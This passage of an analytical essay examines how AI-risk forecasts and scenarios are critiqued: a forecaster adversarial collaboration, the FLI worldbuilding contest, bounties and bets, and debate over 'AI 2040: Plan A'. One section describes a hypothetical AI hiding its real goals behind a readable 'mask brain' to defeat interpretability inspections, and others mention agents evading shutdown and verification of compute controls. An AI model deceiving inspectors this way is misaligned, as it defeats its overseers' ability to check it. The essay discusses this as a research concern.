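| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
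| The US government requires testing before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The groups disagreed most about whether the US would require testing, but the answer wouldn't change the median estimate in either group. A large disagreement about an event is therefore not enough to make it a crux.

The question about METR's tests was the best one for bringing the two groups closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That average includes the likely case in which little happens. If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%. The concerned group's median would then be 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times, although the gap in percentage points would hardly change.

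This is partly arithmetic. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So no single question could have looked very informative to people this confident.

### What has happened to the questions since

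Most of the study's questions run until 2030, so nobody can yet say which group predicted better. Some early evidence comes from the 2022 tournament that the sceptics came from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

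Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so. But across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried forecasters were about long-term risks. The concerned side was less wrong about the pace of AI, but these results don't show that its estimate of the chance of catastrophe is better.

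Events have begun to bear on some of the study's own questions:

- AI solves novel mathematical problems: the sceptics gave this 20% and the concerned group 10%. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, though it warned that some results could contain errors. Even a clear yes would barely have moved either group's estimate of catastrophe.
- Required testing in the United States: the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't count.
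- Self-copying and evading shutdown: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't by itself establish all the abilities in the question.
- AI's forecasting skill: *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on one leaderboard. So far, this also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

### Why did so few people move?

A lack of understanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. By the end of the study, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used, although a few participants still felt misunderstood.

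The decisive evidence may arrive too late. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. Their median estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, and events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about that. *Common Ground* has the same problem, because its authors differ about the long term but expect similar things in the next few years.

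Late evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the groups also drew different conclusions from the same event. Both gave a 5% chance to a theoretical solution to alignment, which would have cut the concerned group's estimate to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* traces such differences to broader worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group began from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. Each group also said it would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds.

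The choice of participants probably mattered too. The organisers left out anyone with an intermediate view, and the sceptics had already remained unpersuaded through a tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments. Without a comparison group of undecided people, the study can't separate the effect of worldview from the effect of selection. It is good evidence that committed opponents seldom convert each other in eight weeks, but weaker evidence about how an undecided reader would respond to the same debate.

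### What joint writing can still do

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Similarly, the policy points in *Common Ground* don't depend on a shared forecast. A government can require audits without deciding whether strong AGI is five years away or fifty. The proposal is also harder to dismiss as one side's obsession when both sides have signed it.

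Joint writing can also settle disputes about what words mean. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies the premises of those debates as definitional, factual, causal or moral. *Common Ground* made real progress on definitions, especially of strong AGI, but left open the main causal question of whether automating AI research would greatly speed it up.

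But when every author has to approve every sentence, vague wording is often the easiest way to reach agreement. The 2023 study is more useful here because it recorded numbers that anyone can check in 2030. The *Common Ground* authors could do the same with their flight to Paris by defining the task exactly and each giving a probability that AI will do it reliably by the end of 2029. If their numbers were far apart, they would have found the near-term disagreement they looked for at the workshop.

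## Do contests, bounties and bets draw useful objections?

People offer money for criticism in the hope of hearing objections that nobody would otherwise write down. In the best-documented contest for AI scenarios, however, the sharpest objections came from people who weren't paid for them. The Future of Life Institute opened a competition in January 2022 for hopeful stories about life with advanced AI, and readers of an online forum criticized the rules before most entrants had started writing. One of those critics was Daniel Kokotajlo, who published AI 2027 three years later.

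### The world that entrants had to describe

The Future of Life Institute wanted a "plausible, aspirational future" that obeyed these ground rules:

- The year is 2045, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as a person at every task, has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector.
- The United States, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, and India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
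- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

Each entry in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding competition needed a timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories, a piece of art, music or video, and answers to 14 questions, such as how the world had avoided an AI arms race. First prize was $20,000, with more for teams, so a team of five would receive double, or $8,000 each. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists 144 teams with 352 members in 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists.

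These requirements probably put off some useful critics. Several forum readers said they could write an entry but had no talent for the required artwork. The advertised prizes were all for building a world, so someone who had only found a flaw in the rules had nothing to submit.

### Could all the rules be true at once?

The first commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and a singularity (a point at which technology changes the world beyond recognition) at about the same time. On that view, no story could be both plausible and consistent with the rules. Another reader worried that stories that followed the rules would teach people false assumptions.

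Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the rules on the grounds that the term "AGI" is vague. Some people who expect gradual change think the world economy will double in eight years before it doubles in two. An eight-year doubling means average growth of about 9% a year, roughly twice the usual rate. If growth reaches 9% halfway through that doubling, and the AI of that time counts as AGI, then four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling, and the singularity is still more than six years away. An entrant could therefore set the story in year five after AGI, before the singularity.

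The commenter Czynski, the contest's harshest critic, answered that an economy growing that fast would already have disrupted world politics. Shah's definition allows for five years of AGI but leaves unexplained why the balance of power would hold during them.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive vice-president, was partly responsible for the rules. He replied that the organisers wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, and had changed one thing at a time instead of looking for the most probable world. He admitted that the result was arguably a bit conservative about AGI's power, but said the forecast on Metaculus, a site he co-founded, was about a 20% chance that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years.

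Even if that figure is right, it covers only one of the rules. If the chance of a stable balance of power after such a slow transition were one in four, the probability of both would be 5%. A probability that low matters because the institute planned to look in the entries for policies worth pursuing. It doesn't disqualify the setting, since the institute had said that worldbuilding is not prediction.

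Czynski thought this plan was dangerous because fiction is not evidence and a future that looks familiar and comfortable is misleading. Jackson Wagner, a reader who later entered the contest, compared the entries to an ambitious start-up's business plan, which describes an unlikely goal so that people can work out how to reach it.

Aguirre gave an example of how this can work in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Participants at a similar event in 2019 imagined AI assistants with a duty to act in their user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client, and the idea led to two published papers. Researchers can judge an idea like that on its merits, wherever it came from. Czynski's warning applies better to policies that work only under the conditions in the story.

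Kokotajlo asked whether entrants could interpret the rules loosely. In his example, an AGI holds all the real power and already has every technology, but people have asked it to release inventions slowly and let the old governments keep making decisions. Wagner thought this was exactly the kind of work the institute wanted, and Kokotajlo said they basically agreed. An entrant could therefore follow every rule and still describe a world that might be very different from the one the organisers had in mind.

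### Winning on "easy mode"

Kokotajlo, writing as kokotajlod, was happy for the stories to have good endings. His main objection was that entrants would be tempted to reach them by setting all the conditions nobody can choose to "easy mode". Whether AI turns out well depends partly on these conditions, which include how fast AI improves after AGI, how hard it is to align, and whether smaller accidents give people a warning.

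He asked readers to imagine a similar contest in January 2020, with prizes for optimistic stories about COVID. People would write about better masks, more obedient citizens, and a virus less infectious and deadly than the real one. A government that based its plans on those stories might impose a lockdown harsh enough to damage the economy but too weak to control the virus.

Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others in a story but 3 in reality. A lockdown that halves the number ends the outbreak in the story, where it falls to 0.75, but the same lockdown would leave the real number at 1.5 and the outbreak would keep growing. The author made the lockdown succeed by lowering the starting number, which no government controls.

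Kokotajlo didn't mind if a story relied on very difficult actions, since people can still aim for them. He wanted the institute to explain to contestants how such actions differ from convenient background conditions, and to mark entries down for relying on the latter. He thought it even more important to warn anyone who planned to learn from the results.

### What the organisers changed

Aguirre "totally" agreed that the interesting stories are those in which things go well because of what people do rather than luck. He said the organisers would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise this. On 21 January 2022 the institute added a paragraph to its announcement. The paragraph describes the ground rules as assumptions, chosen to make participants work out how to avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in power as AGI arrives.

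The rules stayed the same. The new paragraph makes them harder to mistake for a forecast, but it doesn't require entrants to be realistic about the speed of AI progress or the difficulty of alignment. An entrant could still explain how the world avoided catastrophe by assuming that catastrophe was easy to avoid. The institute therefore conceded only part of Kokotajlo's objection.

In the podcast interview that February, Aguirre acknowledged "a little bit of tension" between the power of AGI and a world that still looks much like today's. He said resolving it was part of the entrants' job. Some did so by limiting AGI's role. In one finalist's world, AGI has little practical effect on people's lives, while narrower AI systems transform everything.

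The Future of Life Institute later interviewed the creators of eight winning entries for a podcast series, *Imagine A World*. In the series, the institute says it is not endorsing any one idea. This warning is weaker than the one Kokotajlo had asked for, because it doesn't tell listeners which parts of a world depend on luck.

During the argument, Wagner had half-jokingly suggested balancing the contest with a second one about how everything could go horribly wrong. The Future of Life Institute ran something close to that two years later. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) offered prizes for creative material explaining the risks of superintelligence and drew more than 180 submissions. But contests with opposite briefs mostly produce one-sided work, and neither of these paid anyone to find the weakest step in someone else's scenario.

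### An entrant's confession

Wagner's own entry became a finalist and won a prize. In his story, governments begin using AI to automate routine services in the 2020s, and some find it helps them make better decisions. Others copy them to keep up. The United States eventually uses prediction markets, in which traders bet on a proposed law's effects, to decide which laws to pass. In 2038, American and Chinese military AI systems misread each other's movements, and for about a day both countries believe they are under attack. The scare leads the major powers to merge their leading AI projects into a single safety programme in 2040.

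After becoming a finalist, Wagner returned to Kokotajlo's comment and explained where he was "playing on easy mode". His story makes better government seem effortless and inevitable, but he considered it a long shot that would need many people to work hard. He hoped that inspiring some of that work made up for the story's lack of realism.

By Kokotajlo's standard, this may not be cheating, because people can campaign for better institutions, however poor their chances. The convenient military scare is a clearer case of cheating. It frightens every government without starting a war, and Kokotajlo had named warning shots among the things entrants couldn't control. The timing is also lucky, since the powers take charge of AI research a few years before anyone discovers a design for truly superhuman AI. A reader could test the story by moving that discovery to 2037 and asking whether better government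 would still be enough.

Wagner didn't claim it would be. He wrote elsewhere that humanity "lucks out" in his story, that even his imagined world might fail to build superintelligence safely, and that nobody should cite the contest entries as a reason to relax.

He also reported that the other entries only partly fitted Kokotajlo's prediction. Many were surprisingly gloomy, especially about large companies and the climate. Where entries were too optimistic, it was often because the contestants didn't realise that alignment was difficult. Telling them not to choose convenient settings wouldn't have helped much, because they didn't know that this setting existed.

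### The winner's objections to his own plan

Mako Yass of New Zealand won first prize. In the earlier argument about the rules, he had said that he would enter and that he found five years of AGI without a singularity fairly easy to explain. Yass also commented on Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, a post recommending several entries, to point readers to an appendix that examines his proposals in "brighter and harsher light".

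His entry depends on a way to frighten governments into cooperating. It has four steps:

1. Researchers learn to read an AI's internal knowledge by looking for patterns that match familiar facts, such as the sky being above the ocean and both being blue.
2. They use this to put questions directly to the part of the AI that stores its beliefs, without going through its speech.
3. They ask what it expects to happen. For example, if it had unmonitored access to the internet, would there still be people walking around in 100 years?
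4. If the answer is alarming, they take it to world leaders as evidence of a present danger.

In the appendix, Yass explains how this could fail. An AI that expects an inspection might build a "mask brain", a large and readable set of harmless beliefs, while a small hidden part keeps its real goals and waits. Researchers who sampled its thoughts would almost always find the mask. Yass lists some possible weaknesses in the trick but says he doesn't know how to prevent it.

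The test could also raise a false alarm. A forecast that the number of human bodies will fall sharply might mean extinction, or it might mean that people have freely chosen to live in some other form. Yass found it surprisingly hard to write a question that distinguished the two and was precise enough for a machine.

He replies that the test doesn't have to be reliable, because one believable confession might be enough to make governments act. As a made-up example, suppose there is an even chance that an AI is dangerous, that a dangerous AI gives an alarming answer 40% of the time, and that a safe one does so 5% of the time. An alarming answer then raises the probability of danger from 50% to 89%, while a reassuring answer lowers it only to 39%. Governments could reasonably act on the alarm, but they would be foolish to treat a reassuring answer as permission to go ahead.

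Yass's first version accidentally implied that the test could show an AI was safe, and the organisers let him correct it. He made no similar correction for the mask-brain problem, which he had thought of while writing but pushed aside to finish the entry, hoping that an AI might not think of the trick. He wrote out the objection at length only when he had neither the contest's deadline nor its incentive to present his plan at its best.

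Yass also admitted to smaller plot conveniences. In the story, an international meeting agrees on how to combine everyone's preferences after a week of relaxed discussion. He didn't expect that to happen, but he feared that predicting endless conflict might help cause it. Readers could not have known this from the entry alone. Contest organisers could ask every finalist for such an appendix and publish it beside the entry, so that a writer who admits a weakness isn't at a disadvantage.

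### Did the public round change the result?

Anna Yelizarova, who ran the contest with Aguirre, told the podcast that the public would have a month to vote and comment on the finalists and the judges would use this feedback to rank them. The winners were announced at the end of June. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, describes a long process of screening, reviewing and judging, but doesn't say how public comments affected the ranking. The newsletter also invites readers to keep commenting after the ranking was final, so the institute evidently wanted the comments for other reasons too.

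To tell whether the public's comments changed anything, an outsider would need to see the judges' ranking from before they came in. If the judges had also answered each comment in writing, as the IPCC does, outsiders could have seen which objections they accepted.

Wagner put Yass's entry among his favourites before the judges announced their decision, and someone later congratulated him on how accurate his prediction was. That shows one reader and the judges had similar tastes, but it isn't evidence that readers influenced the judges. Wagner was also a finalist and recommended his own entry as the best. A public round gives every finalist a reason to bring in friends, who are unlikely to look for faults.

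### Bounties for mistakes

The AI 2027 team offered bounties to people who found errors and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. titotal tried for both, with his critique of the timelines model and his story "Slopworld".

The faults titotal found in the model show why errors suit a bounty. The authors could check each one by reading a caption or running the code, so they didn't have to agree with him about the future of AI to decide whether he had earned the money. An alternative scenario can't be checked this way. Somebody has to judge whether it is good, and it can be good without revealing any fault in the original.

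The money probably didn't cause the critique, though. titotal questioned the authors for weeks. If he spent 100 hours, his $500 came to $5 an hour, a low wage for a physicist. He seems to have cared about the subject and thought the model was wrong. A payment of this size works better as a sign that the authors want to hear about mistakes, and as a public admission that they made some, than as an incentive.

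A bounty can also pull attention towards faults that are easy to prove. Someone who reports a wrong number on a graph gets paid at once. The objection that AI research will run short of computing power could matter far more, but the authors can dispute it for years, and nobody would know whether to pay.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried to put a price on the larger questions. In September 2022 it published its own probabilities and offered $500,000 for an argument that moved one of them past a stated threshold, with up to $1.5 million for bigger changes. These were two of the main questions:

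| Claim | Fund's estimate | Prize if it fell below | Prize if it rose above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Loss of control leads to existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

A winning argument had to shift the fund's odds by a factor of about 2.3 to 3.3. That is a large shift to expect from one essay on a subject the fund's staff had studied for years, but not an absurd one.

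The scheme was unusually clear about what would count as success. Critics knew the fund's starting position and how far they had to move it, whereas titotal could get the same information about the AI 2027 team only by asking them. But only the fund's staff could say whether they had changed their minds, so the fund was both the judge and the subject of the test. The thresholds also favored one argument with a large effect over several with small effects. If ten critics each lowered the first estimate by one percentage point, together they would have changed the fund's view as much as a single winner would, and it isn't obvious who should get the prize.

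Nobody found out how well this would work. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund closed without awarding the prizes.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later funded the study of sceptics and concerned forecasters, adopted the idea in 2023. It offered $225,000 for six essays on much the same two questions, but dropped the thresholds. An essay could win by changing a judge's estimate, by changing how uncertain the judge was, or by clarifying what the disagreement depended on. The foundation kept its judges anonymous so that entrants wouldn't write to please a particular person.

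This made it easier to reward a useful argument, but harder to tell what the prizes had achieved. The judges said they did not endorse everything in the winning essays. They said they had liked some for presenting an interesting argument clearly, even though they ended up disagreeing with it, so a prize was not evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

Winning a prize didn't always mean that the contest had produced the essay. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish shared a first prize for an argument about interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within a few decades, they would see less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would have to rise to attract their money. Rates were low, so investors apparently expected neither. The three had posted the essay in January 2023, two months before Open Philanthropy opened its contest, though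 the prize did bring a good objection more readers.

Money also brings legal conditions that don't apply to forum comments. In its *AI Worldviews Contest Rules*, Open Philanthropy required entrants to be at least 18 and warned people from countries it hadn't listed that local law might prevent them from receiving a prize.

### What bets reveal

One advantage of a bet over a prize is that nobody has to judge how persuasive an argument is. The critic also risks something, so a bet is some evidence of the authentic dissent that worked best in Nemeth's experiments. But people who disagree about AI have trouble designing bets that both sides want to win.

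The problem came up in the argument about the contest's rules. One reader distrusted the Metaculus figure that Aguirre had cited. The reader argued that a forecasting score would be worthless after a singularity, so people who expected one would have little reason to take part, and the average would lean towards people who didn't expect one. The reader withdrew a second objection, that forecasters had to tie up their points for years, when Aguirre explained that Metaculus doesn't work that way. Aguirre accepted that incentives skew every forecasting system, but still thought the figure was a good summary of what informed people believed.

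Real-money bets on the end of the world usually pay the pessimist first, because a pessimist who won could not collect afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

It is hard to infer Yudkowsky's beliefs from his acceptance of the bet. If he kept the $100 in a drawer, he should accept only if he put the chance of doom above 50%. If he could invest it at 5% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $189 in 13 years, and he would break even at a probability of only about 6%. His acceptance is therefore consistent with both mild concern and near certainty, and the bet doesn't include either man's reasons for his view.

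AI 2027 also invited bets, but its authors complained that most of the offers came down to the same question. Ten bets on the same outcome reveal little more than one, because each shows that someone disagrees with the conclusion but not which step in the scenario they reject.

A bet can be more useful when both sides have to write down its terms. SE Gyges's offer to bet against AI 2027's 50% figure exposed his misreading of the figure before anyone staked money.

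Authors who want objections from a bet could therefore offer separate bets on a scenario's premises instead of betting on its ending. For AI 2027, the obvious premise to bet on would be how much AI speeds up AI research. But its authors found that number the hardest to grade, so two people would have to agree on how to measure it before betting.

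## How is a scenario attacked when it recommends a plan?

AI 2040: Plan A doesn't claim that its scenario will happen, so a bet against it would prove very little. A plan can be worth attempting even with a 5% chance of success, which would be too low for a good forecast. Critics of a plan have to ask whether governments could adopt it, whether it would work if they did, and whether adopting only part of it would make things worse.

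The effects of partial adoption can matter more than a plan's chance of being adopted, though many critics consider only that chance. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of full adoption, which would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a 20% chance of partial adoption, which would raise the risk by 3 points. Attempting the plan then changes the expected risk by 0.05 × (−10) + 0.20 × 3, or +0.1 points, so it does slightly more harm than good. If partial adoption were harmless, attempting the plan would lower the expected risk by half a point.

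### Testing a policy with a story

In autumn 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a test for policies called "scenario scrutiny". Someone who wants governments to adopt a policy writes a concrete, plausible story in which the policy helps, and notes where the story stops being plausible. A proposal such as "countries should cooperate on AI safety" is harder to agree with once its author has to write down who signs what, and why.

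Part of the test is whether the story's world is in equilibrium, meaning that each major actor does roughly what its incentives favour. One reader of *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* objected that President Trump's tariffs and export controls don't fit this pattern. AI Futures Project replied that the criterion is only a sanity check. A plan can rely on a president acting against his incentives if its author gives a reason to expect it. Another reader pointed out that every story assumes, without saying so, that somebody has the authority to pause, inspect or punish, and that a policy can fail because nobody has that authority in reality.

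The AI Futures Project's experience suggests that scenario scrutiny finds contradictions. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says it often wrote up ideas it liked and then found that they conflicted with another part of the story. But the method is less effective at catching optimism, because the person defending the policy also decides what its opponents do in the scenario.

### What Plan A proposes

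Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040: Plan A*, call their proposal the least bad plan they know of, and "plausible enough to aim for". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and delay it until 2040. The deal works roughly like this:

1. Governments track the world's large stocks of AI chips and briefly halt the most advanced AI development.
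2. Companies in several countries resume work. They must publish their research, but not their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI).
3. AI improves mainly because companies add chips, not because they find better algorithms. Governments can count or destroy chips, but nobody can make the world forget an algorithm.
4. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular "continue" messages from the other. If one side cheats, the other can wreck its computing power, which the authors call mutually assured compute destruction.
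5. AI stays at about the level of top human experts for several years, while researchers work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

The plan is not a halt to growth. The authors' economic model has world output rising about 200-fold during the 2030s.

They want governments involved because they doubt that companies will slow down enough on their own. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, Kokotajlo once asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research. The typical answer was that it would have a three-month lead and would give up one month of it for safety.

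### One rule, two stories

A passage set in 2031 shows how an author can skip over a difficulty. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Because research is public, everyone notices. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States bans it too.

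In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn (2026) objected that this scene contains no procedure for reaching a decision. International agreements normally limit how countries settle disputes, but here the outcome depends on who can threaten more effectively. A government would hesitate to let its rival cripple its economy without knowing what would happen first.

On LessWrong, a reader of the AI Futures Project announcement wrote a competing scene under the same rules. An Indian company publishes a method that supposedly makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter and that the paper leaves out details. The American regulator has 200 staff, who also handle complaints about biased AI and an ocean data centre that harms fish. Before talks make progress, European and American companies copy the method.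 Later tests suggest that the AI may be becoming more deceptive, but nobody calls the president for another month. The reader doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

In the paper's scenario, the breakthrough is obvious and world leaders have time to deal with it. Kokotajlo once accused contest entrants of setting conditions to "easy mode", and the paper does the same with these two. The Indian story shows that the plan needs a way to handle a series of small, ambiguous improvements, though it isn't evidence that regulators would fail.

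The same reader wanted governments to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, and one of the authors answered with a story of his own, set in 2040. Talks about restarting AI have dragged on for years, and a secret project with 100,000 chips is a few years from automating AI research. The project would matter little in Plan A, where everyone else has far more computing power, but it could be decisive in a world without chips. Each side found a weakness in the other's proposal by writing a scene that the proposal's supporters had no reason to write.

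### Before and just after publication

At least two people have publicly described the feedback they gave before the plan was released. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could accelerate, warned about the plan's growing stock of chips. The published plan discusses this danger but still includes the growing stock.

The other reviewer co-wrote a 2025 proposal for deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. He complained that the authors had not mentioned the proposal, although their idea of destroying compute closely resembles it and he had told them so. They called this an oversight and promised a footnote. Authors can evidently overlook an objection even when they receive it in time and agree with it.

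After AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo said his team might print sceptics' critiques alongside a future scenario, but the launch announcement for Plan A contained none. The scenario does describe rival plans, including Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI progress. One of the authors says Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

The day after the launch, Thomas Larsen published a list of further work. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* discusses Davidson's criticism and one by Richard Ngo, and asks for equally detailed scenarios of competing plans. It also names many weaknesses in the authors' own plan:

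- The team disagreed about how well secret AI projects could do, and remains very uncertain.
- The plan needs governments to agree eventually on whether thieves can steal model weights.
- The economic model is "relatively scrappy", and nobody on the team is an economist.
- The plan would cap the number of robots, but the authors have no good way to measure robots for this purpose.
- The authors don't know whether to ban AI superweapons. A ban would reward anyone who built them in secret, but without one there could be an arms race.
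- They know much more about AI than about politics, and want research on how China's Communist Party would see the deal.

This disclosure is much more useful than a general warning about uncertainty, because critics learn where to look. The authors also said they might offer prizes for work on these problems.

### Would the two governments sign?

Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answered that he was aiming for careful analysis and hoped more politically skilled people would turn it into something persuasive. He told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen. That is a reasonable defence of publishing an unlikely plan, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to spend years campaigning for it.

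The more specific objections concern motives. The authors expect China to want a deal because it is losing the AI race. 1a3orn estimated the American lead in AI at about eight months, but noted that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity generation. 1a3orn doubted that such a confident country would accept inspections this invasive. One of the authors conceded that the argument is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't realise how dangerous a short delay could be. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

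That reply moves the problem to the other country, since both must sign the deal. The country that is ahead has a strong reason to sign only if it fears AI itself, and not just its rival. A LessWrong reader raised the related concern that a deal that benefits China as a whole might still weaken Xi and the officials around him, who would make the decision.

Csaba Tóth, commenting on the launch post, asked why the American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies. The authors made his question harder to dismiss when they wrote, in their reply to Krier, that the president can already "hijack" a company by using the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over industry.

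### What if the deal breaks down?

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson (2026) compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The plan's deal holds back algorithms, but the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Anyone who broke the deal could use all of that computing power to speed up AI research.

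Larsen's list estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same relationship holds for increases, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take much less time later:

| Effect of ten times more computing power | If the deal fails in 2033 | If it fails in 2040 |
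|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times faster | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 6 times faster | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times faster | 6 days | 2 hours |

A commenter pointed out that some steps take time no matter how many chips a company has. If the original year included ten week-long experiments that had to be run one after another, the explosion would take at least ten weeks. The shortest times in the table are therefore hard to believe, but even ten weeks would give governments little time to detect cheating, argue about it and act.

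Davidson's main worry is that a country wouldn't attack if the other cheated. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. Here, the victim of cheating has to attack first, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. By 2040 it would have about half as much active computing power as the United States, but about a tenth as much if both sides' data centres were destroyed and only older chips in storage were left.

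He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. 1a3orn notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas detecting an AI breakout might depend on the judgment of experts who often disagree.

Larsen responded that a version of Plan A could limit chips instead of algorithms, which might be easier to enforce. Davidson leans towards starting with chip limits but isn't sure, because better algorithms are more likely to leak to secret projects and may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. He also fears that the plan would help China catch up and leave it in a stronger position to win a later race. Larsen doesn't address that objection in his list.

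### Can anyone verify it?

The scenario assumes that a secret Chinese project would have about 500,000 top-end chips, while legitimate projects worldwide would use about 100 million for AI research. Its central estimate is that with 200 times fewer chips, a year of work would take roughly 60 years. Published research would speed up the secret project, and one reader took the scenario to mean that the project would succeed in about 2044. Requiring algorithms to be published therefore makes legitimate research easier to check but also helps cheaters.

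Outside research partly supports the verification plan. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) describes workable ways to check some international AI agreements, but Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices with AI, such as weapons. This is consistent with the scenario authors' uncertainty about superweapons, and it is a problem for a plan that fills the world with robots.

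One commenter pointed out that the plan states how confident inspectors should be that they have counted the chips, but gives no comparable figure for how much forbidden research someone could hide inside permitted work. He asked for such numbers, and nobody in the thread replied.

### Who would hold the power?

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, argued that the plan gives states tools for repression, because inspectors could read what passes through AI systems and the checks are designed to catch countries that break the deal, not officials who abuse it. 1a3orn used the plan's limits to quantify the privacy problem. Consumer services that keep no record of what people ask could run on up to 100,000 chips' worth of computing power, while services without that protection could run on up to 100 billion chips' worth. At those limits, about a millionth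 of the total computing power would have the strongest privacy guarantee.

The authors replied that governments can already see into data centres if they want to, and that the plan spreads power by putting more companies and countries at the frontier and letting the public check how AI is trained. They said every alternative except a complete halt would be worse for privacy. They also conceded to 1a3orn that the plan would still work with much more private use, and without its ban on releasing advanced model weights.

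A commenter on 1a3orn's post answered that any plan that protects the public has a similar version without the protections, which the governments in charge would prefer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* indirectly supports this worry. He expected most people never to read the plan, and listed the five points he thought they would discuss. The list includes slowing down, making a deal with China, and monitoring computing power and threatening to destroy it, but it omits making research public, which is the protection the plan relies on most. If politicians also remember only those five points, they could adopt the controls without that protection.

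The substance of the authors' reply to Krier was more persuasive than its tone. They accused him of misrepresenting them, sometimes with good reason. For example, he had called the plan de facto nationalisation, although the companies stay private under it. But readers complained that the reply was angry and treated ordinary disagreements as false statements. One asked the authors to say which quotations were false and which they merely disagreed with. Larsen answered that all the quotations were misleading to varying degrees and that he probably wouldn't have time to go through them again.

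A reader disputed the scenario's claim that published code and training data would let users check an AI better than its weights would. An author then acknowledged that the passage was somewhat misleading, because most of the training data would remain in a database that only AI systems could inspect.

### Too slow, or not slow enough?

A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that a slowdown would needlessly delay useful inventions if the danger is exaggerated. Krier made a similar point, and the authors replied that AI as good as the best human experts would spread quickly enough without superintelligence.

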